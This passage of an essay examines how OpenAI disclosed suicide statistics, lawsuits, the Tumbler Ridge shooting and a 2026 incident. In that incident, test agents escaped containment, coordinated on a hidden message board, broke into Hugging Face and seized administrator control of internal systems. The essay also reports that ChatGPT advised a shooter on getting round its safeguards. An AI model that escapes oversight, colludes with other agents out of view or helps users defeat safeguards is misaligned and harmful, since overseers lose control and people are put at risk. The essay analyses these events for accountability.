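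OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that false alarms are a further problem, and compared its task to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 is ill and a test is right 99% of the time, then among a million people it will detect 99 of the 100 who are ill, but also flag about 10,000 who are healthy. OpenAI did not publish the accuracy of its own system, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 1.35 million were really planning suicide, or how many others the system missed.

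OpenAI said that its latest update had reduced responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65 to 80%, which was the most prominent figure in the post. A reader could not work out from this figure how many people came to harm, because the company left out several necessary facts.

One missing figure is the share of ChatGPT's replies to suicidal users that fell short before the update, which OpenAI didn't give for real conversations. If it was 10%, a 65% reduction would leave 3.5%. If it was 1%, the same reduction would leave 0.35%. OpenAI did give before-and-after scores for a set of deliberately difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which the share of acceptable replies rose from 77% to 91%. Failures therefore fell from 23% to 9%, or by about 61%. But OpenAI warned that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary use, so they can't supply the missing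 figure.

The reader would also need to know how many replies were involved. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, but did not say how many messages people send. Even a complete count of bad replies would not show how many people were harmed, since one person may receive dozens and another may ignore the only one they get. OpenAI also decided which replies counted as bad, and its outside clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable.

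OpenAI also says in a footnote that it measured the changes against the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August 2025, four months after Adam Raine died. He had used the older GPT-4o. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o in difficult conversations found 39 to 52% fewer undesired answers. That is a real improvement, although OpenAI put a larger figure at the top of the post. The two figures come from different measurements, so the gap between them may mean little.

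The October post was still much more informative than the August one. OpenAI stated its main caveats and published an estimate that no outsider could have forced it to release, which implies that more than a million users a week showed signs of suicidal planning. Readers could learn roughly how common distress was among ChatGPT's users and how far the software had improved on OpenAI's own scale. But the post mentioned no deaths or lawsuits, so readers would not learn from it that anyone had accused ChatGPT of contributing to a death.

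### The posts of 2026

By early 2026 there were many more such accusations. At the end of January, a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Coordination means one judge handles the issues the cases share.

OpenAI reported this on 27 February in the same update that gave its user count. Under the heading "Litigation updates", it said that the court had coordinated "a number of mental health-related cases" and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more. It asked readers to reserve judgement because first filings in lawsuits often leave out relevant circumstances. This is reasonable, because the company may hold records that complicate the plaintiffs' account.

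This was clearly better than in August, when OpenAI left out the litigation. But it did not say how many cases there were, although the court's order was public, or that some were about people who had died. It described the cases as "mental health-related" and as "incredibly heartbreaking situations". A reader who did not follow the news might have thought they were all about users who became depressed or delusional, as some are.

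OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, published on 14 May 2026, did not mention deaths or lawsuits. In it, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes when a user shows signs of serious risk. ChatGPT can consult them in later conversations, when a request that looks harmless by itself might mean something different given what the user said earlier. Readers who had also seen OpenAI's August 2025 post could tell that the company had followed up on a weakness it admitted there, when it said it was researching how to protect a user who expresses suicidal intent in one chat and then opens another.

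The May post contained less evidence about real users than the October post. OpenAI called the dangerous cases "rare" and "uncommon" but published no rates. It reported that safe responses had "improved by 50%" in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% in tests that spanned several conversations. It did not give the scores before or after the improvement.

Readers can work out some of what is missing. OpenAI was measuring how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response, which can't exceed 100%. If "improved by 50%" means the score rose by half, it must have started at two thirds or lower, because a higher score would have risen past 100%. If it means 50 percentage points, the score must have started at 50% or lower. Either way, ChatGPT had previously failed at least a third of these tests. The tests were deliberately hard, so this is not how often it failed real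 people, but "improved by 50%" gives no hint of those failures.

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide three weeks before that post. His father later sued, alleging that ChatGPT had romanticised death in conversations with Mathias and had not alerted anyone when he expressed suicidal thoughts. The May post can't fairly be faulted for leaving him out. The family said they went without information for three months, and Tech Justice Law (2026) announced the lawsuit only in October. Nothing so far shows that OpenAI knew of the death in May, so, unlike the 13 coordinated lawsuits, it was not a known incident then.

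The litigation has continued to grow. As of 1 December 2026, 33 coordinated cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The families argue that ChatGPT is a product, while OpenAI argues that it is a service. This is a central dispute because the law holds makers of defective products to a stricter standard. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The Raines' central claim, that ChatGPT contributed to their son's death, is still unproven.

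### Can a company acknowledge deaths without naming anyone?

A company has good reasons not to name a dead user in a safety post. Relatives may not want strangers to know how someone died or that the person had confided in a chatbot, especially if the family has never spoken publicly. But Garcia and the Raines had already told their sons' stories in open court, so mentioning their lawsuits would have revealed nothing private.

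OpenAI named the Raines three months after its first post, on the day it answered their complaint. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) offered the family sympathy and said that the company's response to the court included "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances". Because his chat transcripts were sensitive, OpenAI had filed them under seal, so the public could not read them. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. OpenAI was right to be careful with a teenager's private messages, and a defendant has to answer the accusations against it. But the family wanted more of the record to be public than the company had proposed, so their privacy is a weak explanation for leaving the death out of a safety post.

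Guidance on reporting suicide gives companies another reason for restraint. There is evidence that prominent or detailed coverage can lead vulnerable people to imitate a death. The World Health Organization therefore advises journalists not to describe the method, sensationalise the story or suggest that a suicide had one simple cause, and encourages them to say where readers can find help. The advice is for news media, but it suits a page like OpenAI's August post, which people in crisis may well come across. It also supports some caution about blaming a chatbot, or clearing one, before the facts are known.

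None of this requires a company to leave out deaths. It can state that a user died by suicide without describing the method, dramatizing the death or giving a cause.

Pending litigation is harder to dismiss as a reason for the omission, because plaintiffs can quote whatever a defendant publishes. It explains why OpenAI would avoid saying that ChatGPT had contributed to Adam Raine's death, particularly while it was still reviewing the complaint. But OpenAI could still have mentioned the lawsuit. It discussed the case in November 2025 and the coordinated proceedings in February 2026, when both were pending.

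In 2024, Character.AI acknowledged the death of "one of our users" without naming the person or conceding anything about the cause. If the company had repeated that acknowledgment in the blog post, readers would have known why it was announcing a suicide pop-up. OpenAI could have published a similar acknowledgment in August 2025: "The parents of a ChatGPT user who died by suicide have sued us. We are reviewing their claims and do not yet know whether ChatGPT played a part."

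Leaving out a person's name offers little protection when there is only one lawsuit, since anyone can look the case up, but it protects people better as the cases multiply. In February 2026 OpenAI could have said how many of the 13 lawsuits involved a death without pointing to any family. The number would have needed careful wording, because a company usually learns of a user's death only if a relative, a reporter or the police tell it. The total would therefore miss some deaths, and it would include others in which the chatbot played no part. OpenAI had handled a similar problem in its October post, where it published uncertain estimates of distress and explained their flaws in footnotes.

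## OpenAI's April 2026 post and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Companies usually learn of a user's death from outsiders, but in the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI staff had read the user's conversations and debated whether to call the police about eight months before she killed anyone.

### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

Over several days in June 2025, the user described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and, separately, whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account.

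About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to refer the user to the police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting. Some saw signs of real-world violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but management decided against it. A spokeswoman later told the *Journal* that a referral required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", and that the user's activity had not met that standard.

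That threshold required a danger to be both credible and imminent, so it did not cover a dangerous person who was not about to act. The shooting was still about eight months away, and a reviewer who asked only whether the user was about to attack someone could have correctly answered no.

There are good reasons to set a high threshold for referring users to the police. Novelists and history students also write about violence, and a mistaken referral can send armed police to an innocent person's home. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users wrote something this alarming, reviewers would have to pick out the few who meant it from 900 cases a week. The June 2025 decision may therefore have been an honest mistake, but how OpenAI later described its safeguards is a separate question.

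### What OpenAI disclosed after the shooting

On 10 February 2026 the user, then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. At the local secondary school she killed five students and an educational assistant and wounded about 25 other people, then killed herself.

OpenAI representatives met British Columbia government officials the day after the shooting. The two sides had arranged the meeting before the shooting to discuss an OpenAI office in Canada. OpenAI did not mention its concerns about the shooter, according to The Canadian Press' *No mention of concerns from OpenAI day after Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The day after the meeting, the company asked the province for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which was investigating.

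Whether this silence was an omission depends on what the OpenAI employees at the meeting knew. The request for a police contact suggests that OpenAI had connected the shooter with the banned account by 12 February. It is less clear that anyone had made the connection a day earlier, or had told the employees who went to the meeting. A company that has just discovered such a link also has good reason to tell the police before anyone else.

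The public learned of the account from the *Journal*. On 20 February OpenAI confirmed that it had considered referring the account to police the previous June, according to The Associated Press' *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (2026). Four days later its senior staff met federal ministers in Ottawa. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, said they had brought "no substantial new safety measures", quoted in Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). The justice minister warned that the government would make changes itself if the company did not act quickly.

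O'Leary wrote to Solomon on 26 February. She confirmed the ban and said that in June 2025 OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. She also disclosed that the shooter had used a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching people who come back after a ban for violence, but it missed the shooter. The company discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public, and then gave the account to the police.

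O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI had made its criteria for reporting users to the police more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. She added that if the company came across the June 2025 account now, it would report it.

She did not say exactly when the criteria had changed. In a letter sent 16 days after the shooting, she wrote that OpenAI had brought in outside experts to refine them "several months ago", which suggests a date before the shooting. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer when reporters asked for the date.

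The date matters because OpenAI could have applied its new criteria to accounts it had already banned for violence. If it adopted them in the autumn of 2025, reviewing the June account again might have led to a referral before the shooting. O'Leary didn't mention any such review. Her wording also allows for further changes after the shooting, so the version of the criteria that would have led to a referral may not have existed before then.

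She also left out that employees had urged a referral, though the *Journal* had already reported it. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the changes "cold comfort" and asked for a national reporting standard, arguing that companies cannot be trusted to set their own thresholds. Global News noted that Canada's privacy law did not require companies to report alarming behaviour to the police.

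Cia Edmonds, whose 12-year-old daughter Maya Gebala was shot in the head and neck, filed the first lawsuit against OpenAI on 10 March in the Supreme Court of British Columbia (Patriquin, 2026, *Mother of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim sues OpenAI*). In late April the local newspaper, *Tumbler RidgeLines*, printed a letter in which Altman said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*).

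### The post beside the letter

By 28 April, OpenAI had admitted in writing that its threshold had failed to catch the case, that its check for returning users had failed, and that it had changed its criteria. *Our commitment to community safety* mentions all three subjects but includes none of these admissions.

| Subject | Letter to the minister, 26 February | Post, 28 April |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for telling the police | "we have made our referral criteria more flexible" | "our referral criteria is flexible" |
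| Outside experts | They "now help us assess difficult cases" | They "help us assess difficult cases" |
| Banned users who return | The system missed the shooter's second account | A ban may include "steps to detect and stop the opening of new accounts" |
| Why OpenAI is making changes | "what we have learned in the wake of these events" | "observed usage, emerging risks, and input from internal and external experts" |

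The first two rows differ by only a few words. A minister who read "made more flexible" and "now" could tell that the criteria used to be stricter and that OpenAI had only recently brought in the experts. The post leaves those words out, so its readers could easily suppose that OpenAI had always had flexible criteria and taken expert advice.

The explanation that follows, about users who do not mention a target, means and timing, is nearly the same in both documents, so the writer of the post probably worked from the letter or from an earlier text that the letter drew on. This makes it unlikely that the company forgot where the policy came from, although the writer may have copied the explanation from an internal document that did not mention the shooting.

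The passage on new accounts comes closest to a half-truth, because OpenAI could truthfully describe steps that it knew had already failed. Harrison Dupré added that OpenAI's customer service has been found encouraging people to open new accounts after a deactivation. If so, customer service was undermining the safeguard, and readers would have had even less reason to rely on it.

Near the end of the post, OpenAI listed "when people repeatedly try to misuse our services" among its hard cases. A reader who already knew about the second account might recognise this as a reference to it, but to anyone else it would look like a general remark about repeated misuse.

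OpenAI's wording about contacting the police became firmer over eight months. In the post it published on the day the Raines sued, two months after the Tumbler Ridge ban, it said that if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, "we may refer it to ...". In April 2026 it wrote "we notify law enforcement" about conversations that point to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Read literally, this is a stronger promise with a lower threshold, because "may refer" became "notify" and the harm no longer had to be serious or physical. OpenAI did not say whether it intended the new wording as a change of policy.

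It was reasonable for the August 2025 post to leave out the June account, because nobody had yet been hurt and OpenAI had no business discussing a private user's conversations. When the April 2026 post used the same kind of sentence, the matter was no longer private, and OpenAI knew that its threshold had kept it from calling the police about a user who went on to kill.

That case also followed the procedure in OpenAI's post almost exactly. Under that procedure, software flags an account, trained staff read the conversations in context, the most worrying cases get a deeper investigation, and the company bans the user or calls the police. In June 2025, the software flagged the account, people read it, and the company banned the user. A reader of those steps would probably expect OpenAI to call the police about a user who alarmed several reviewers, but OpenAI knew of one it had not reported.

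A careful reader could infer from one sentence in the post that OpenAI bans many violent users without telling anyone. OpenAI wrote that most of its enforcement, "including bans for violence", happens directly between the company and the user, which accurately describes what happened to the Tumbler Ridge account. But OpenAI then explains that it contacts others when a case is sensitive, so the sentence reads as a remark about minor cases.

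OpenAI also did not say who makes the final decision. It described the reviewers' training and the role of outside experts but did not mention senior managers, although in June 2025 managers turned down the employees who wanted to call the police. OpenAI did not say how many users it had reported, before or after it changed its criteria. O’Leary had promised "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement" as part of the company's work with Canada. OpenAI may have given these figures to officials privately.

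### How Futurism exposed the omission

Harrison Dupré's article appeared the day after the post. She compared OpenAI's text with the *Journal*'s reporting, the admission about the second account and Altman's apology, all of which were public. She also knew that reporters were already asking OpenAI about the seven new lawsuits, which ordinary readers could not have known.

*Tumbler Ridge victims’ families sue OpenAI* (Sagan, 2026) identifies the plaintiffs as the families of Maya Gebala and of five children and an educational assistant who died. They sued the company for negligence in a federal court in northern California. Bond reported that OpenAI's statement to the press about the lawsuits referred to its "zero tolerance" policy on using its tools to assist violence. The post includes the same policy, which slightly supports Harrison Dupré's case that the lawsuits prompted the post, though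 OpenAI may well have been repeating a stock phrase.

The post's timing may have had causes other than the lawsuits. Altman's apology was in the news that week, and OpenAI may have wanted to explain its policies to people who had read about it. OpenAI may also have planned the post for some time, since it was preparing to announce safeguards for long conversations, which it did in May. The first explanation connects the post to Tumbler Ridge as much as the lawsuits do. Only the second would make the post independent of the shooting, and it is hard to see why a post about violence that happened to be due that week would avoid the subject.

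Harrison Dupré listed other violence that people had linked to ChatGPT. The closest parallel is the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people. In chat logs that *The Florida Phoenix* obtained, the accused man asked whether a shooting at the university would make the news. His last request before the killings was for help with his gun's safety catch, and ChatGPT reportedly gave him detailed instructions. Florida opened a criminal investigation shortly before OpenAI published its post.

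Unlike the admitted failures in monitoring and referral at Tumbler Ridge, the Florida case involves an allegation that the chatbot itself answered questions it should have refused. OpenAI began its account of its safeguards by explaining that it trains models to refuse "instructions, tactics, or planning" that could enable violence, so a reader would want to know that prosecutors were investigating an apparent exception.

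OpenAI denies responsibility for the Florida shooting and has told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Florida's attorney general has since also brought a civil suit.

The evidence for the rest of her list is uneven. Investigators found that a soldier had used ChatGPT to help plan a truck bombing. In another Florida case, a man accused of a killing is "said to have" asked it about disposing of bodies. In Connecticut, a man killed his mother and himself. According to chat screenshots that the *Journal* found, ChatGPT had supported his delusion that she was spying on him and trying to poison him. "Linked to ChatGPT" covers all of these cases, though the chatbot's alleged role ranges from feeding a delusion for months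 to being asked a question after a killing.

A list of this kind can't show how often ChatGPT contributes to violence. With hundreds of millions of users, some killers will have used it as they use a search engine. Harrison Dupré's complaint was that OpenAI had not acknowledged a single case, though OpenAI could fairly have objected if anyone had asked it to catalogue them all. The post opens by saying that people who bring up violence with ChatGPT are mostly asking about the news, trying to understand an event or expressing fear. It mentions "potentially dangerous" conversations but does not say that any came before a killing.

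### Omission or concealment?

Harrison Dupré's article includes no explanation from OpenAI for what its post left out. OpenAI could argue that it had already disclosed the facts, and that nobody expects a policy page, which describes current rules, to recount the history of each one.

This answers a charge that OpenAI concealed the ban, the decision not to call the police, or the second account. By late April, OpenAI had told the authorities about all three, and newspapers around the world had reported them.

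The post may still have misled people, because its audience was different. O'Leary wrote for the Canadian government, and Altman for a town that already knew what had happened. The post was for anyone who wanted to know what OpenAI does about violent users. Some would have seen the coverage of Altman's apology, which *Fortune* published on the same day as the post. A parent or teacher who read the post months later might know about the shooting in Canada but not that OpenAI had banned the shooter.

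The earlier disclosures also make pending litigation a weaker excuse for the omission. OpenAI had made these admissions in February, and Altman apologised while Edmonds's lawsuit was already under way. Repeating the admissions in the post would have taken only one sentence linking to O'Leary's letter, and would have given the plaintiffs no new information.

O'Leary and Altman had talked about what OpenAI's staff did, but neither had told the public what ChatGPT said to the shooter. This is a more serious problem with the claim that the facts were already public.

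The American magazine *Mother Jones* reported in September that ChatGPT had advised the Tumbler Ridge shooter on how to get round its safeguards. In November it reported that the chatbot had praised a 3D-printed ammunition device she had made, calling it "super cute", and later suggested improvements. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes both articles and notes that the November one quoted several unnamed sources.

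If these reports are right, the most serious omission in the April post was in the passage about refusals. OpenAI told readers that it trains ChatGPT to refuse help with violence, while its records contained conversations in which ChatGPT had given such help to someone who then killed eight people. The company held the logs of both accounts and had given the second account's logs to the police. It would be surprising if nobody there had read them by the end of April, but no public evidence shows who had or what they concluded. The charge could still become more serious than omission, depending on what OpenAI's staff knew and whom they told.

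### The lawsuits

Thirty people who were at the school during the shooting sued OpenAI in early September, raising the number of American lawsuits from seven in April to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Eby blamed OpenAI for the new cases, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). His government announced a lawsuit on 21 September. By November there were 41 lawsuits, including one from the local school district.

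The September complaints added the accusation that OpenAI's investigators had recommended calling the RCMP and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled them. The plaintiffs said that the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone in his chain of command made the decision, and that Altman ratified it. They made this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party thinks is true but can't yet prove from its own knowledge.

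Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the decision. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and denied that public relations had played any part. He did not tell her who had made the decision, which the April post also omits.

OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in Canada, where the victims, the shooter and the police were (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*). In mid-September it also filed dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California. They added that British Columbia's wrongful-death rules could limit some families' compensation to little more than funeral expenses.

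A further motion followed on 18 November. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) sets out the main arguments on each side. OpenAI said that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games, and that the company had no duty to warn the police. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had relied on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argued that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

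The court may well accept that reply, since the duty developed for a profession with training, licences and a small number of patients. But "We notify law enforcement", in the April post, sounds like a description of an obligation, while OpenAI argues in court that no law requires it to notify anyone. On that view, its promise to the public rests on a voluntary policy that the company can change when it likes, and did change at some point around the shooting. The two positions are consistent, because a company can do more than the law requires, but a reader deciding how far to rely on the promise would want to know that it was voluntary.

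### The fight over the records

OpenAI also tried to keep the shooter's conversations out of public view. In September, British Columbia's attorney general said the company had refused to share them with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). When the plaintiffs quoted the logs in court papers, OpenAI asked the judge to seal them. It cited British Columbia's privacy law, the ongoing police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that limits the disclosure of electronic messages.

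Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley denied most of the request on 3 December. She found that OpenAI had not "met their burden" of giving specific and compelling reasons for secrecy. Neither the police nor the province had asked her to seal anything, and the province opposed sealing. OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. She also thought blanket secrecy was "particularly inappropriate" when the press had already reported so many of the conversations.

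The judge allowed a few redactions, including exchanges with "tactical advice and operational guidance" on making weapons such as explosives. That description suggests that the logs contain dangerous material, but it doesn't show how much of it came from ChatGPT. She refused to redact sexual content because a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems.

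OpenAI's fuller defence became public a few days later, when the court released a less redacted copy of its motion. The company accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It said ChatGPT had refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and urged her to seek professional help more than 500 times, according to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

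These figures are relevant because a plaintiff who quotes only the worst replies gives a partial picture of a long record. But the number of refusals is hard to judge without the total number of dangerous requests. Refusing 1,800 of 1,810 would be a strong record with ten failures, while refusing 1,800 of 3,000 would mean ChatGPT helped the shooter 40% of the time. OpenAI's total also doesn't rebut the specific allegations, since a chatbot can refuse many requests and still give dangerous help in response to another.

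The plaintiffs say that an update to ChatGPT in autumn 2025 made it easier for the shooter to get violent content. OpenAI replied that the new version gave her several safety messages in a row, that she complained about this and said she would switch to another AI tool, and that her use then fell by more than 90%. But OpenAI had closed her first account in June, so this exchange almost certainly took place on her second. By OpenAI's own description, then, ChatGPT was repeatedly steering a banned user towards safety while the system meant to detect her return failed to do so. The model's refusals may have worked well, but apparently they did not lead anyone at OpenAI to find the account.

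British Columbia's Information and Privacy Commissioner, an independent regulator, is investigating OpenAI's handling of the case and ordered the company to produce certain internal records. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for BC's *Newsroom* announced on 27 October that OpenAI was challenging the order. The company has asked the province's Supreme Court for a judicial review, in which a judge decides whether the regulator acted within its powers, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI did not immediately comment, according to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

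A company has the right to ask a court whether an order is lawful, and the regulator may have asked for too much. This would be concealment if OpenAI is keeping information from someone entitled to it, but that is hard to tell until the court rules.

The chat logs can show what ChatGPT told the shooter, but not who decided against calling the police, when OpenAI changed its criteria, or why it left Tumbler Ridge out of its April post. Those answers are more likely to be in the company's internal messages. If Corley dismisses the lawsuits, the plaintiffs will lose their main chance of seeing those messages.

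## How OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in stages

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. An agent is a copy of an AI model that works through a task on a computer by itself. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face in trying to pass it, though nobody had told them to attack anyone.

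The attack on Hugging Face was a loss-of-control incident, in which AI agents act outside the limits their developer set. The families suing over Tumbler Ridge are still trying to get OpenAI's internal records, but after this attack the company published a good deal about its own failures without a court order. It published this information over five weeks, so readers can compare its early statements with what it later said it had known.

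### The first two notices

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's network over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face had records of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The company said it was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data and did not know which AI model was responsible. It guessed that the attacker had either bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model or used a freely downloadable one without restrictions.

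Five days later OpenAI (2026) published *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. The title makes the companies sound like partners facing a shared problem and omits that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI admitted this in its opening paragraph, and the two companies were working together, so the title would mainly mislead people who read no further. Cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow News (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*) that the post was "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

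OpenAI's post identified one of the models as GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had just released, and mentioned a more capable unreleased one. It explained that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for a test called ExploitGym, and that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers. The post called these findings preliminary. It did not give the date of the attack or the number of agents, or explain why OpenAI's staff had not stopped the attack. The software developer Simon Willison counted three public documents that helped explain the event: Hugging Face's notice, OpenAI's post and the academic paper on ExploitGym.

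One sentence in the post was close to a half-truth. After describing how a model had got into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". A reader would conclude that OpenAI had caught its agents attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), which came out in August, gives a less flattering order of events:

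- **17 July.** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the attack had exposed OpenAI's data.
- **19 July.** A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems. Nobody yet connected this with Hugging Face.
- **20 July.** OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack.

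The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI didn't learn for another week that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face had found the address of an OpenAI server in its evidence and might soon have traced the attack to OpenAI without being told. Still, OpenAI told the public a day after making the connection, whereas Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging for three weeks before the company described it publicly.

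### The pressure for details

*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by 24 July several people in the industry were asking for more information. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, wanted "far more details" so that others could learn from the attack. She also asked AI companies to be more open about how they use their models internally. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, asked for a detailed transcript to learn whether the agent in charge had known about the hacking or whether its subordinates had drifted from its goals.

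Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies risks from AI, posted a list of 13 points to investigate. The security company Penligent published a table of eight things it said OpenAI had not disclosed. The table was a little unfair, because it included which models were involved and what task they had been given, and OpenAI's post had at least partly answered both.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the company was "really trying to understand everything that happened". A spokesperson promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had thanked OpenAI in a quotation at the end of its post. But on 25 July, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, he publicly asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and the details of the attack.

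Hugging Face published its own technical account on 27 July. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, compared its 23 pages with the short update that OpenAI added to its post the next day. Hugging Face gave exact dates for the attack, 9 to 13 July, and counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. One of its engineers noted that the agents only simulated potentially destructive commands. But Hugging Face could describe only what happened on its side. OpenAI had the evidence about how the agents had escaped, what they were trying to achieve and who had noticed.

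OpenAI's update of 28 July answered some of these questions. It named the software the agents had used to reach the internet, and described the unreleased model as a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release and had now locked away. It also disclosed that the agents had used accounts on four other services during the attack. In brackets, it mentioned "a few accounts accessed as part of other evaluations", which meant that agents had also got into outsiders' accounts during other tests. It didn't say whose accounts these were or when the agents had accessed them.

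On 29 July OpenAI added that Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would study the agents' behaviour and publish their findings.

### The Black Hat talk

OpenAI's account changed most on 5 August, when its staff said at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, that the attack had followed a second escape. In the first, agents swapped notes on a hidden message board throughout May and June and eventually reached the internet, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026). Staff cleaned up the system, but agents escaped again two days later. OpenAI did not realise they had escaped again until after Hugging Face announced that it had been hacked.

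OpenAI also disclosed in the talk that agents had gone on to gain administrator control over part of its own research systems.

Until then, a reader of OpenAI's post could reasonably have thought that one test had gone wrong once. In response to the wider pattern emerging at several companies, fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to keep its records of the incidents, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wanted AI executives to explain "what other incidents like this they failed to catch".

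### The reports of 26 August

OpenAI published its 37-page technical report on 26 August, together with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the 91-page outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) put the number of agents using the board at "thousands", which is too high.

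How alarming these numbers are depends on which agents are counted. Only a small percentage of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched found the board. But among 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. Outsiders can't calculate the overall rate exactly because OpenAI removed some figures from the investigators' report as trade secrets.

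#### The earlier warning signs

OpenAI dated the first message on the board to 12 May. It also disclosed three occasions on which its staff had seen signs of trouble before the attack:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to.
- **27 June.** After a security alert, responders traced unusual activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
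- **5 July.** Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the internal service that hosted the board, after heavy use by agents had crashed it. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Responders had identified the board only eight days earlier, so anyone who asked the right colleague could have learned about it, though OpenAI's account is plausible for a large company. OpenAI's technical report says of this failure that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its summary says they "should have".

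#### The motive

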